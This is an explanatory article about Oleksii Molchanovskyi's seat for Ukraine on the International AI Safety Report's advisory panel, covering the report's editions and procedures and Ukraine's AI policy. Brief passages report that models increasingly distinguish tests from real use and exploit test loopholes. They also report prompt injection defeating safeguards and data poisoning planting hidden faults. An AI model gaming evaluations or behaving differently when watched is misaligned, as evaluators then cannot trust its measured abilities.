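# Oleksii Molchanovskyi and Ukraine's seat on the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel

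## The report and Ukraine's nominee

Oleksii Molchanovskyi is a Ukrainian educator and innovation manager who holds Ukraine's seat on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report. The report is a recurring scientific review of what the most advanced AI systems can do, what risks they carry and what safeguards exist. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs it, and an independent Writing Group drafts it. Governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members, who advise Bengio on the content. Molchanovskyi works at the Ukrainian Catholic University in Lviv and chairs the expert committee that advises Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation on AI. The report's interim edition of May 2024 and the July 2025 version of the UK government's list of panel members both list him for Ukraine.

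### From Bletchley Park to a standing report

In November 2023 the UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Thirty nations, including Ukraine, agreed to support an international, independent report to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks of "frontier" AI, the most capable systems of the day. As the summit's host, the UK commissioned Bengio to deliver the report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) page. Bengio had won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board.

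The UK also supplied the staff through its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which hosts the Secretariat. The government agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the Secretariat until they settle on a long-term international home. This arrangement raises the question of who controls the text, and two parties to it have given assurances of independence. Bengio wrote in the interim edition that it had been important to him that the UK agreed to complete independence for the scientists, and the UK government states that neither industry nor any government influenced the content.

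The report covers general-purpose AI, which the latest edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. This includes language models, image and video generators, some robot-control systems, and AI agents, which act on a computer with little supervision. It excludes spam filters, which have only one function. The definition also covers some programs that predict the shapes of biological molecules, because a model that has learned to predict protein structures can also help predict how proteins interact or where small molecules will bind to them.

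Developers build such systems with deep learning. They feed very large amounts of data through a network of simple computing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the network makes mistakes. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand, which is one reason developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

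### The editions and their findings

Six months after it was commissioned, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented the interim findings of 75 experts to the AI Seoul Summit. The experts noted that five years earlier, the best language models could rarely produce a coherent paragraph. By May 2024, some could hold long conversations, write short computer programs and generate video from a description. The experts disagreed about future progress. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. They agreed more about safeguards, finding that developers had various technical methods for reducing risk but that all had limits, and that techniques for explaining why a model gives a particular answer were especially weak.

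The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. The number of contributors had grown to 96, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had joined the 30 countries, the EU and the UN as a nominating body. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) reported that two of the inputs behind the new abilities were growing every year, the computing power used to train leading models by a factor of about four and the size of training datasets by a factor of about two and a half. If the trend held, some models at the end of 2026 would be trained with roughly 100 times as much computation as the largest model of 2023, and by 2030 with 10,000 times as much. Shortages of data, chips, capital or electricity could break the trend.

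The 2025 edition separated harms that people already suffered, such as fraud with cloned voices and sexual deepfakes, from those for which evidence was only starting to appear. Biological weapons belonged to the second group. In new experiments, a general-purpose system sometimes did better than human experts with internet access at planning how to produce such weapons, and one company raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". Actual attempts would still have needed substantial further resources and expertise. Bengio also warned of a global divide, because nearly all development takes place in a few Western countries and China, and the rest of the world could become more dependent on them.

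That edition was out of date before it appeared, because the experts had stopped writing on 5 December 2024 and OpenAI released early test results for a model called o3 in the weeks before publication. Bengio added a Chair's note saying that o3 had outperformed every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. On one of them, it had performed at a level that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to consider the report's risk assessments with these results in mind.

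Bengio addressed the problem of pace with the Key Update, a shorter publication between full editions. The first came out in October 2025, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) attributed most of the year's biggest gains to changes in method rather than size. Developers now rewarded models for reaching correct answers and let them use more computation on intermediate steps before replying. Several models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of its six problems.

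The update's most useful measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Researchers measure length by how long skilled people need for each of a range of software and reasoning tasks. Within a year the longest time horizon had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours. This rise is hard to reconcile with the slowdown that some experts had thought most likely in May 2024. Preliminary analysis pointed to similar rates of improvement in other kinds of work, such as operating a computer by sight, though AI systems did worse there and the evidence was more limited.

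Scores on fixed tests also rose. In August 2025 the best models answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems from over 100 fields, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024. The best systems also went from about 40% to over 60% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Bengio and colleagues interpreted such scores cautiously. One analysis found that models' output matched up to 35% of the SWE-bench Verified text word for word, so the models had probably seen some of it in training.

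The second update, in November 2025, turned from abilities to safeguards. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies with a Frontier AI Safety Framework, which sets out the tests and protections a developer intends to apply as its models improve. That was more than double the number at the start of the year. But a skilled attacker given ten attempts could still get past a model's defences about half the time through prompt injection, which means feeding the model text designed to circumvent its safeguards. Other researchers had shown that 250 malicious documents in the training data could be enough to plant a hidden fault. Models whose weights anyone can download trailed the leading closed models by less than a year, and developers cannot recall them once they are released.

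The second full edition, with over 100 contributing experts, appeared on 3 February 2026, ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India. It is narrower than the 2025 edition, which had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The new edition concentrates instead on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. Bengio wanted it to complement the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a new and separate UN body that considers broader concerns. Bengio and colleagues also cautioned that the same risk may take different forms in different countries, depending on how widely people use AI and on local infrastructure and institutions.

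They found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The first Key Update gave a higher figure, two hours, because it required agents to succeed only half the time. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than one person in ten used AI at all.

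On cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues cited a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations, but it remained uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it.

One finding from February is relevant to all the others. It had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release.

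### Molchanovskyi's posts

The contributor lists of the 2024 and 2025 editions list one affiliation for Molchanovskyi, the Expert Committee on the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine. The *AI Committee* page of the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine gives his title as Director of Innovation at the Ukrainian Catholic University. *UCU lecturer calls on Ukrainian companies to share their AI implementation cases*, on the technology news site dev.ua, describes him as head of the university's Innovation Office and founder of its master's programme in Data Science. An older profile in The Odessa Review describes him as the programme's academic director and says he was trying to build a data science course of international standing at a small private university.

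He also teaches on the programme. His introductory AI course covers how the technology affects business and society, where it might go next and what threats it brings, but not how to build models. Students spend two to three months working out whether an AI product already on the market would be worth adopting for a real task at a Ukrainian company or organisation. Molchanovskyi recruited the companies through a public call on Facebook, and dev.ua expected the class to take on about five projects. His experience differs from that of the Writing Group, most of whom come from research institutes and university departments that study AI or its effects.

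### Ukraine's AI Committee

He chairs the Expert Advisory Committee on the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine, an advisory body under the Ministry of Digital Transformation. The government makes the formal decisions. The Cabinet of Ministers, for example, approved Ukraine's concept for the development of AI in December 2020, after a year of public argument in which the committee's head had taken part.

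That head was Vitaliy Goncharuk, who held the post from 2020 to 2022. The committee therefore existed by 2020, and Molchanovskyi cannot have become its chair before 2022. In *The War in Ukraine and AI Regulation*, published on Futurium, Goncharuk wrote that the committee's policy work stopped after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and that some members went to the front while others volunteered, worked for the authorities or advised the military on technology. By May 2024 Molchanovskyi was representing Ukraine on the panel under the committee's name, and the UK's list of July 2025 explicitly describes him as its chair.

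The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine lists 35 people on the committee, officers included. Tymofiy Mylovanov, president of the Kyiv School of Economics, is co-chair, and a ministry official, Anastasiia Bystrytska, serves as secretary. Four subgroups divide the work:

| Subgroup | Head | Head's post |
|---|---|---|
| AI and public administration | Andrii Zablovskyi | Board member, Swedish-Ukrainian Chamber of Commerce |
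| Education and AI | Dmytro Chumachenko | Associate professor, Kharkiv Aviation Institute |
| Defence and security | Andrii Latysh | Head of data science and AI in the non-profit defence sector |
| AI regulation | Tymofiy Mylovanov | President, Kyiv School of Economics |

Molchanovskyi leads none of the four. Many of the other members are lawyers or privacy specialists. Others include university scientists, founders of technology companies, the technical head of computational linguistics at the writing-software company Grammarly and a school computer science teacher from Lviv. Oleh Dubno, who manages the ministry's AI unit, is the only ordinary member from the ministry. Outsiders can apply to join through a form on the committee's page.

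## What the advisory panel does and what a member can change

Panel members advise the Chair, Bengio, who has the final decision on the report's scope, its content (including the wording) and who joins the Writing Group. These rules come from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, a short document of principles and procedures published on 1 February 2024. It does not provide for votes, and no member or government has a veto.

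### From nomination to final text

Each participating government and international organisation nominates one person to the panel. The procedures set no qualifications for nominees. The Secretariat works with the governments to assemble the panel, and membership should come up for review after each AI summit. Bengio appoints the other main contributors, including the writers and a group of senior advisers, mostly prominent academics, who give the writers direction.

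The panel should meet at least twice while each report is being developed, with Bengio as chair. Members comment on drafts, and the Secretariat collates their comments and coordinates the edits. In his foreword to the interim edition, Bengio thanked the panel for comments on the scope and later on the full draft. A member probably has more influence at the scoping stage, because comments on a finished draft are unlikely to bring back a topic that Bengio has ruled out of scope.

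When members disagree, Bengio and the Secretariat try to bring them to a consensus, and if they fail, Bengio decides. The panel then receives a near-final version. A member who still objects may have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix, but cannot change the text or delay publication.

The public can see little of this. The UK government stated in the principles that the process should be open and publicly known, but the procedures do not require anyone to publish the panel's comments, minutes of its meetings or reasons for rejecting a suggestion. If Molchanovskyi persuaded the writers to change a paragraph, readers could not tell from the report that he had done so.

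Some public descriptions have made the panel sound more powerful than it is. In a UK government press release of the same day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, Bengio said of the report that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing". On its page for the interim edition, the UK government credits the panel with overseeing the work, but the edition's own disclaimer assigns that job to the Chair.

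### Changes since 2024

The 2024 procedures cover the interim edition and the full edition of January 2025, which the UK government planned as two versions of one report. They require a review and an update before any further report, so this requirement first applied to the February 2026 edition. The UK government's page for the procedures shows their original publication and a new list of members in July 2025, but no revision of the procedures. The Secretariat may have reviewed them and found nothing to change, or it may have changed its practice without publishing new rules.

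The review process changed between editions. For the interim edition, Bengio took input from the writers, the senior advisers, specialists on particular sections and a few civil society organisations. He excluded company representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. By January 2025, companies were reviewing drafts too. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers, about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, then reviewed a consolidated draft. Bengio and colleagues write that they considered the reviewers' feedback and incorporated it "where appropriate". They do not say that they gave feedback from a government's nominee more weight than feedback from a company.

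The description of the panel's job also became narrower. The 2024 procedures refer to advice on the report's content. Since the first Key Update of October 2025, Bengio and colleagues have stated that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy. The contributor pages of the 2024 and January 2025 editions have no such statement.

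### Ireland's recorded objections

Page 86, near the end of the interim edition, is headed "Differing views". It has two entries, both from the Irish nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland.

Seoighe first objected to the tone, which he considered too negative. He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but he thought its language could make readers think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He argued that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

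In his second entry, he asked for later editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and which regulatory approaches might reduce the harm. He also wanted the report to cover human rights assessments carried out before developers build and deploy a system, and called their absence a significant omission.

No other member appears on the page, so Molchanovskyi recorded no dissent there. This does not show that he agreed with everything in the edition, because recording a view was optional, and a member whose comments the writers had already accepted would have had nothing left to record.

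In an interview for Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025), Seoighe said that Ireland had objected to the treatment of human rights in earlier drafts and that the team in the UK had dealt with the point in later versions. He also described himself as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts and named three academics, including the AI ethicist Susan Leavy of University College Dublin. He recalled that Leavy joined the core writing group, although the 2025 edition lists her as a senior adviser.

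This is one member's account of his own influence, but it is the clearest evidence available of what a member can do. Seoighe got a subject into the text and connected national experts with the people writing it. He had less success with regulation, since the 2025 edition still declined to comment on which policies might be appropriate. The opening pages of the 2025 edition state that AI helps people and organisations in most of its applications, while those of the interim edition contain no such statement. It is unknown whether Seoighe's complaint about the tone prompted the addition.

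Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition lists a "Differing views" page in its contents. The procedures also allow dissent in footnotes, so the missing page does not prove that every member was satisfied. Both editions acknowledge that contributors disagree on some questions, without attributing positions to individuals.

### Military AI

Ukraine has been fighting a full-scale war since 2022, and Molchanovskyi's committee has a subgroup on defence and security. Yet the military uses of AI on which Ukraine has the most to contribute are largely outside the report's scope. The interim and 2025 editions exclude lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. Bengio and the other contributors said they left these weapons out because other forums deal with them. They also classed the weapons with narrow AI, the specialised systems that the report generally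 excludes. The 2026 edition has no section on military use, and its statement of scope does not mention the subject.

The report still covers several threats that matter in wartime. The 2026 edition has sections on cyberattacks, influence and manipulation, and biological and chemical risks, and it covers states as well as criminals. Ukrainian evidence about hostile cyber operations or AI-generated propaganda would therefore fit the report, but evidence about autonomous drones mostly would not. It is unclear whether evidence about a language model that helps military staff sort intelligence would fit. Such a model would meet the report's definition of general-purpose AI, and the exclusion of autonomous weapons does not clearly apply to it.

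A member could ask Bengio to widen the scope, but the decision would be his. Nothing public indicates whether Molchanovskyi has asked.

### Who holds the seats

Molchanovskyi is in the contributor lists of May 2024 and January 2025 and in the UK government's list of July 2025. The 2026 edition's contributor pages list Ukraine among the nominating countries but refer readers to a website for the members' names.

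The author list shows that Oleksii Molchanovskyi still held the seat when the 2026 edition came out. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) credited 92 authors, including him, when they posted *International AI Safety Report 2026* to a public research archive on 24 February. The list gives no roles, but his name falls in an alphabetical run of 32 people that begins after the senior advisers. That number matches the 29 countries and three international organisations that nominated someone for this edition, and most of the 32 were already known as panel members. The citation printed in the edition itself also includes him.

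Of the 32 people on the May 2024 list, 24 are on all four lists, including Molchanovskyi. The table compares Ukraine's seat with some whose holders changed.

| Seat | May 2024 | January 2025 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Oleksii Molchanovskyi | Oleksii Molchanovskyi | Oleksii Molchanovskyi | Oleksii Molchanovskyi |
| Australia | Bronwyn Fox | Bronwyn Fox | Awaiting nomination | Liming Zhu |
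| Kenya | Mary Kerema (interim) | Nusu Mwamanzi | Mary Kerema | Mary Kerema |
| United Arab Emirates | Marwan Alserkal | Marwan Alserkal | Noora AlMalek | Noora AlMalek |
| United Kingdom | Angela McLean | Chris Johnson | Chris Johnson | Chris Johnson |
| United States | Saif M. Khan | Saif M. Khan | Abby Warren | No nominee |

The most important of these changes was to the American seat. Warren, a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce, was on the list in July 2025, but the 2026 edition does not name the United States among the nominating countries. Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier versions and declined to sign the final one. It is unclear whether US officials objected to the content or were simply withdrawing from international agreements.

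Australia's case is more ordinary. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), Zhu is research director of Data61, part of the national science agency. The department also names four Australian civil society and industry organisations that contributed, so Australia could comment through them as well as through its seat. The 2026 edition's acknowledgements list no recognisably Ukrainian organisation.

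More than half of the members worked for a government, a public agency or an international organisation, according to the job titles in the July 2025 list. Mona Nemer, for example, is Canada's Chief Science Advisor, and Ahmet Halit Hatip is a director general at Türkiye's industry and technology ministry. Brazil, Chile, China and India nominated academics. Japan's member, Hiroaki Kitano, is chief technology officer of Sony Group, and Mexico's, José Ramón López Portillo, is managing director of LobsterTel. The titles are not entirely reliable. South Korea's Kyoung Mu Lee, an engineering professor in the earlier lists, has the same title as the Nigerian minister's adviser, probably because of a copying error.

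Molchanovskyi falls between these groups. He works at a university, but the lists identify him by his position on a committee that advises a ministry.

Russia has no seat on the panel, because the UK chose the member countries from those it had invited to Bletchley Park. The UN's separate scientific panel has a Russian member, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations.

### Legitimacy and independence

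Government nomination has the advantage of bringing in people from Indonesia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine who might otherwise have had no part in the report. Nearly everyone who wrote the 2026 edition works in North America or Western Europe. A ministry also gains someone who has read the drafts and can explain why a finding is uncertain. China's participation is also valuable because it is one of the few countries where companies develop leading models.

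The drawback of letting governments nominate members is that they may choose people who depend on them. An official could press for gentler treatment of a risk that their ministry has neglected, and outsiders would not know, because the comments are private. Governments can also nominate company representatives, whom Bengio kept out of the interim edition as a precaution. Japan put a Sony executive on the panel.

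The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that a UN panel on AI handle outside interests more openly. It proposed separate advisory councils for industry and civil society, and a limit of three experts with industry ties in each working group. Under such rules, readers would at least know which interests an adviser represented.

Bengio and the UK government have several replies to the charge that governments can influence the text. The writers have full discretion over it, the panel's feedback is technical, and the report leaves out policy recommendations, the part governments would have most reason to dispute. Each edition also has a disclaimer that separates the report from the people and governments behind it. Until October 2025 the wording was that the report "does not represent" the views of the Chair, any individual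 contributor or any supporting government. Bengio and colleagues softened this to "does not necessarily represent" in the second Key Update and kept that wording in 2026. Under either wording, it would be a mistake to cite a finding as Molchanovskyi's opinion or Ukraine's position, even though he is a listed author.

These assurances come from people inside the process, but two episodes support them. Ireland's nominee thought the interim edition was too gloomy, and Bengio published it with the complaint attached. The United States withheld its support in 2026, and the report was still published.

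The same arrangement limits how much political support a nomination provides. The UK government said that practice at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had helped inspire the report's principles, but governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and Bengio's panel has no such step. Line-by-line approval is slow and lets a reluctant government weaken a sentence, but it makes the summary hard for participating governments to disown afterwards. Without it, the writers can work faster and more freely, but Ukraine and every other country with a seat remain free to ignore their findings.

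## Molchanovskyi's public statements and policy work

Under the 2024 procedures, panel members should also share and promote the report in their countries. Molchanovskyi has made no known public comment on the report, and there is no known Ukrainian translation or launch event. He may have briefed the ministry or his committee privately, which would count as sharing the report but leave no public record.

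Some other governments have promoted the International AI Safety Report. Australia's industry department has a web page that introduces the 2026 edition's findings to Australian readers, which it updated in June 2026. The UK government published an Arabic version of the 2025 executive summary. Officials did this work in both cases, so the lack of a known Ukrainian equivalent may have more to do with the ministry than with Molchanovskyi.

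### Talks and teaching

Molchanovskyi's most direct statements about AI concern education. The longest are in the September 2025 Facebook post in which he asked companies for projects for his students. In dev.ua's English version, he wrote that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and deep learning "are far from the only scenario" for AI's future. He did not name the alternatives he had in mind, say whether he thought they would be safer, or list the threats the course would cover.

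He told the companies that by taking part they could test "whether it is advisable to implement AI" at all. This is a cautious way to recruit businesses, since the answer could be no. But the post is a course announcement, so it is weak evidence of any position on AI risk.

In November 2023, Molchanovskyi's committee and an NGO called Progressive ran a 30-hour training course on AI for educators. Lviv University's *Advanced Training "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Education"* lists an open lecture by Molchanovskyi, "Artificial Intelligence: Formation", but does not describe its content. Other speakers led the sessions on ethics, academic integrity and using generative AI to design courses. The university lists him as head of the committee, so he probably took that role between 2022 and late 2023.

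In 2026, Molchanovskyi and the Ukrainian Catholic University organised a conference on the digital transformation of universities, where he joined a panel called "AI Challenges in the University". American University Kyiv's *Sergiy Tytenko Represented AUK at the "Digital Transformation of Universities" Conference* (2026) does not include Molchanovskyi's arguments, only those of AUK's deputy dean, Tytenko, who said that generative AI was making software engineers more capable rather than replacing them.

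There are no comparable quotations from him on regulation or national strategy. His statements on those subjects come mainly from a consultancy's summaries of events where he spoke.

### The UNESCO readiness assessment

That consultancy is the Policy and Management Consulting Group (PMCG), for which Molchanovskyi led a study of how prepared Ukraine is to use AI ethically. The study is his most substantial documented policy work. UNESCO hired PMCG, and the European Commission paid for the work. The contract also covered Georgia and ran from 3 September 2025 to 27 February 2026, according to PMCG's *AI Readiness Country Report for Georgia and Ukraine*.

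The study follows from the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in 2021. UNESCO developed its Readiness Assessment Methodology to help governments put the recommendation into practice. Assessors examine a country's laws and regulations, technical infrastructure, economic and scientific capacity, education system, and social and cultural conditions. They also consult officials, companies, academics and civil society groups, because much of what they need to know, such as whether agencies cooperate, does not appear in legislation or statistics. They write a diagnostic report and a synthesis report, and then a country report with recommendations for the government.

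PMCG and UNESCO launched the Ukrainian study in Kyiv on 12 November 2025. American University Kyiv's *Viktor Putrenko participated in the inaugural meeting* gives the same date. Molchanovskyi outlined the aims and timetable and introduced the three planned documents. PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine* describes these as a means of strengthening institutions, raising Ukraine's international profile and supporting a national AI strategy. It does not quote Molchanovskyi, but it quotes Chiara Dezzi Bardeschi, who heads UNESCO's office in Ukraine, on resilience and trust, and Oleksandr Bornyakov, a deputy minister of digital transformation, who said the recommendations would support the renewal of state AI policy.

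At the launch, Sofiia Klymchuk, an AI policy consultant on the PMCG team, announced a steering committee of ministries, regulators, academics, NGOs, companies and international organisations to guide the study and validate its main stages.

The team then held consultation workshops in Lviv on 12 January 2026 and in Kyiv on 15 January. Participants discussed gaps in AI governance, education, the capacity of public bodies, data protection and public trust. PMCG's *Shaping Ethical AI Readiness in Ukraine* (2026) paraphrases only one remark by Molchanovskyi, that the workshops had brought out both strengths and risks in Ukraine's AI development and that he valued the active discussion. PMCG does not specify the risks. It planned workshops in four cities for Georgia, a much smaller country. The war may explain the difference, but two workshops are a narrow base for judging conditions across Ukraine.

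Molchanovskyi presented the finished report at the National AI Readiness Forum in Kyiv on 16 April 2026. PMCG's *Advancing AI Readiness for Resilient Growth in Ukraine* (2026) summarises the findings:

| Strengths | Gaps |
|---|---|
| Strong digital governance | No comprehensive regulatory framework |
| A dynamic IT sector | Weak coordination between institutions |
| High connectivity | Too little investment in innovation |
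| A growing pool of AI talent | Too few AI skills across the workforce |

Molchanovskyi also made policy recommendations, but PMCG's summary does not list them. The four gaps could apply to many countries, and without the recommendations it is hard to tell which he would have the government address first. Speakers on the forum's three panels included a deputy education minister, a representative of the human rights ombudsman, university staff and company heads, so the findings reached some people who could act on them. On 15 June, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation opened a public consultation on a draft AI strategy to 2030, but it is unclear how much of the draft came from the assessment.

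Molchanovskyi chairs the committee that helped the ministry plan its approach to AI regulation, and he then led this study, which assessed the state of AI regulation among other things. His position probably gave the team good access to officials and companies, but it also meant he was partly judging a policy his own committee had helped shape. The steering committee provided some outside scrutiny, although ministries also had seats on it. The team still listed the missing regulatory framework among the critical gaps.

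The International AI Safety Report covers questions about AI capabilities, risks and safeguards that have mostly the same answers in every country. For the assessment, PMCG's team instead examined whether one country has the laws, institutions and skills to use AI responsibly, and the answers would be different for Georgia.

Bengio and colleagues, for example, considered what AI agents can do in cyberattacks, while a readiness assessor would ask whether a country has trained enough specialists and made an agency clearly responsible for AI. A government needs both kinds of answer because it can have excellent institutions and still misjudge what a new model can do.

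A readiness assessment must also end with policy recommendations, which the International AI Safety Report omits. Molchanovskyi therefore had much more room to propose policies in the UNESCO study than he has on the panel.

### The roadmap and the White Paper

The regulatory gap that Molchanovskyi presented in April 2026 was partly deliberate. On 6 October 2023, the ministry had published a roadmap that put off an AI law until companies had time to prepare. The state would first give companies guidance and voluntary tools, and in a second stage Ukraine would adopt a law similar to the EU's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on AI systems that pose greater risks. The ministry calls this a "bottom-up" approach.

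Business people, scientists and educators from Molchanovskyi's committee helped develop the roadmap, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023). The committee also initiated a strategy session with Ukrainian AI companies. The ministry did not say which members took part or what they changed, and Molchanovskyi's first documented appearance as chair came a month later. The announcement quotes only Bornyakov and Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister at the time. Fedorov emphasised military uses, saying AI helped Ukraine track Russian troops and equipment, shoot down missiles and guide drones.

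On 25 June 2024, the ministry presented a White Paper that set out the approach in more detail. In the English version, *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (2024), the ministry describes the text as analytical material for consultation and says it is not a formal public policy document under Ukraine's law on law-making. Companies could therefore use it to see what the ministry intended, but it placed no duties on them.

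The committee's part in the White Paper is harder to establish. In its announcement, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* (2024), the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine thanks projects with American and British funding and does not mention the committee. The clearest connection is a glossary of AI terms, which the ministry and the committee jointly updated to help carry out the roadmap and the White Paper. Shared definitions matter for a future law because the meaning of a term such as "AI system" determines which products the law covers. The glossary is evidence that the committee helped implement the White Paper, but not that it helped write it.

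The ministry planned several tools for the voluntary stage:

- Companies would assess how their products affect human rights, using a method the state provides.
- They could sign voluntary codes of conduct and follow published recommendations, both general ones and ones for fields such as education and journalism.
- They could develop and test products in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where experts check them against future legal requirements. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine intended these checks to go further than the human rights assessment.
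- Reputable NGOs would review complaints about AI-related rights violations on digital platforms and pass them on to the platforms, as the International Bar Association's *Regulation of artificial intelligence* explains.

### Why voluntary measures came first

Bornyakov argued for this order mainly on economic grounds. When he presented the White Paper, he said that "drastic moves" could slow the sector's development. Early preparation should also help companies sell in the EU, where customers and regulators will expect them to meet the AI Act. In Ukrinform's *Ukraine develops AI regulation roadmap*, Fedorov added that matching the EU's legal regime in the second stage would make it easier to work with European partners and attract investment.

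Another argument for waiting is that a law on AI needs a regulator with people who can inspect AI systems, and Ukraine did not have one. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine set aside two to three years to build up the future regulator and prepare the industry. In October 2023, the EU had also not yet agreed on the final text of its own AI act, so a Ukrainian law based on the draft might soon have needed rewriting.

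The Ukrainian side argued in the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's AI road map seeks to balance innovation and security* that voluntary risk assessments would show businesses which parts of their products needed improvement. This is plausible for companies that want to find problems, but less convincing for those that suspect their product is harmful and would rather not investigate.

The main objection to putting voluntary measures first is that the companies most likely to cause harm have the least reason to take part. Guidance from the ministry and the ombudsman is non-binding, as the law firm CMS notes in *AI laws and regulation in Ukraine*, so a company that ignores it breaks no AI-specific rule. Fourteen IT companies have formed a self-regulatory organisation under the voluntary code, according to Mezha's *Ethical implementation of AI*. Others can join if they meet its criteria. The fourteen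 are probably a small share of the industry, since the ministry ranked Ukraine second in Central and Eastern Europe for its number of AI companies.

The ministry stated in the White Paper that companies must still obey existing laws during the voluntary stage, including those on personal data and intellectual property. Ukrainian companies that sell AI systems in the EU must also comply with the AI Act there. Because a voluntary code gives people little to enforce, protection is weakest for those in Ukraine who suffer harm that general laws do not cover well, such as an unfair automated decision that nobody will explain.

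The April 2026 findings do not settle the argument. The lack of a comprehensive framework was predictable at that point, since the ministry had planned to legislate later. PMCG's summary does not give the number of companies that assessed their products or describe what they changed as a result, so it cannot show whether the first stage worked.

### From voluntary codes to a law

The timetable has since become tighter. In October 2025, *AI regulation* (2025), from the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, gave 2027 as the date for establishing a culture of self-regulation and 2030 for bringing EU standards into Ukrainian law. A few months earlier, Fedorov had sounded less committed to the second stage. NV's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025) reported that he said Ukraine's AI market was not developed enough to need strict European-style regulation, although companies still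 needed some legal framework.

Ukraine's bid to join the EU left less room for such doubts. In March 2026 the European Commission gave Ukraine its accession conditions, which include aligning its AI legislation with European standards. A national programme approved in April called for a separate AI law, according to the Judicial and Legal Newspaper's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026). The same newspaper reported in *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026) that by 20 June the ministry had announced a move from self-regulation to drafting the law, and a parliamentary committee's working group had held its first meeting.

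The change came two years after the White Paper, at the short end of the preparation period the ministry had allowed. Accession is enough to explain the timing, so the change does not show that companies or the future regulator were ready.

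## Ukraine in international AI safety bodies

Besides its seat on the report's panel, Ukraine has signed declarations at two AI summits, signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI and become an observer on the EU's AI board. As of June 2026, none of these steps had placed a binding duty on Ukraine. The declarations are political statements, parliament had not ratified the treaty, and observers on the board do not have to apply the EU law it discusses.

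### Summit declarations

Ukraine signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, at the summit that led to Bengio's report. *Ukraine signed international declaration on AI safety* (2023), published by the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, describes the declaration as an agreement to cooperate on AI safety research and develop risk-based regulation. The declaration sets no deadlines, and nobody checks whether its signatories cooperate.

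Deputy Minister Georgiy Dubynskiy represented Ukraine and spoke mainly about cybersecurity. He said AI could make computer systems much more secure but could also make attacks on them easier and more successful. He wanted regulation that would not stop AI's development.

He represented Ukraine again in Seoul in May 2024, where 27 countries and the EU agreed on a Ministerial Statement, which is also non-binding. *Ukraine joins global cooperation on safe AI development* (2024), published by the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, lists the statement's three goals as "AI security, innovation, and inclusiveness". The first is usually called safety in English, but Ukrainian has one word, *bezpeka*, for both safety and security. Dubynskiy said the signature signalled Ukraine's commitment to responsible AI and that the country was already using AI in many areas. The ministry's announcements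 from the two summits do not mention Molchanovskyi.

The summits continued in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. In its draft AI strategy of June 2026, the Ukrainian government lists the Bletchley Declaration among the international frameworks it has adopted, but no later summit text. The list also omits the Seoul statement, which Ukraine did join, so the omission of the Paris and New Delhi declarations is no evidence that Ukraine rejected them.

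### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024. It is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Ukraine signed it in Strasbourg on 15 May 2025, after 15 other governments, including those of the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan.

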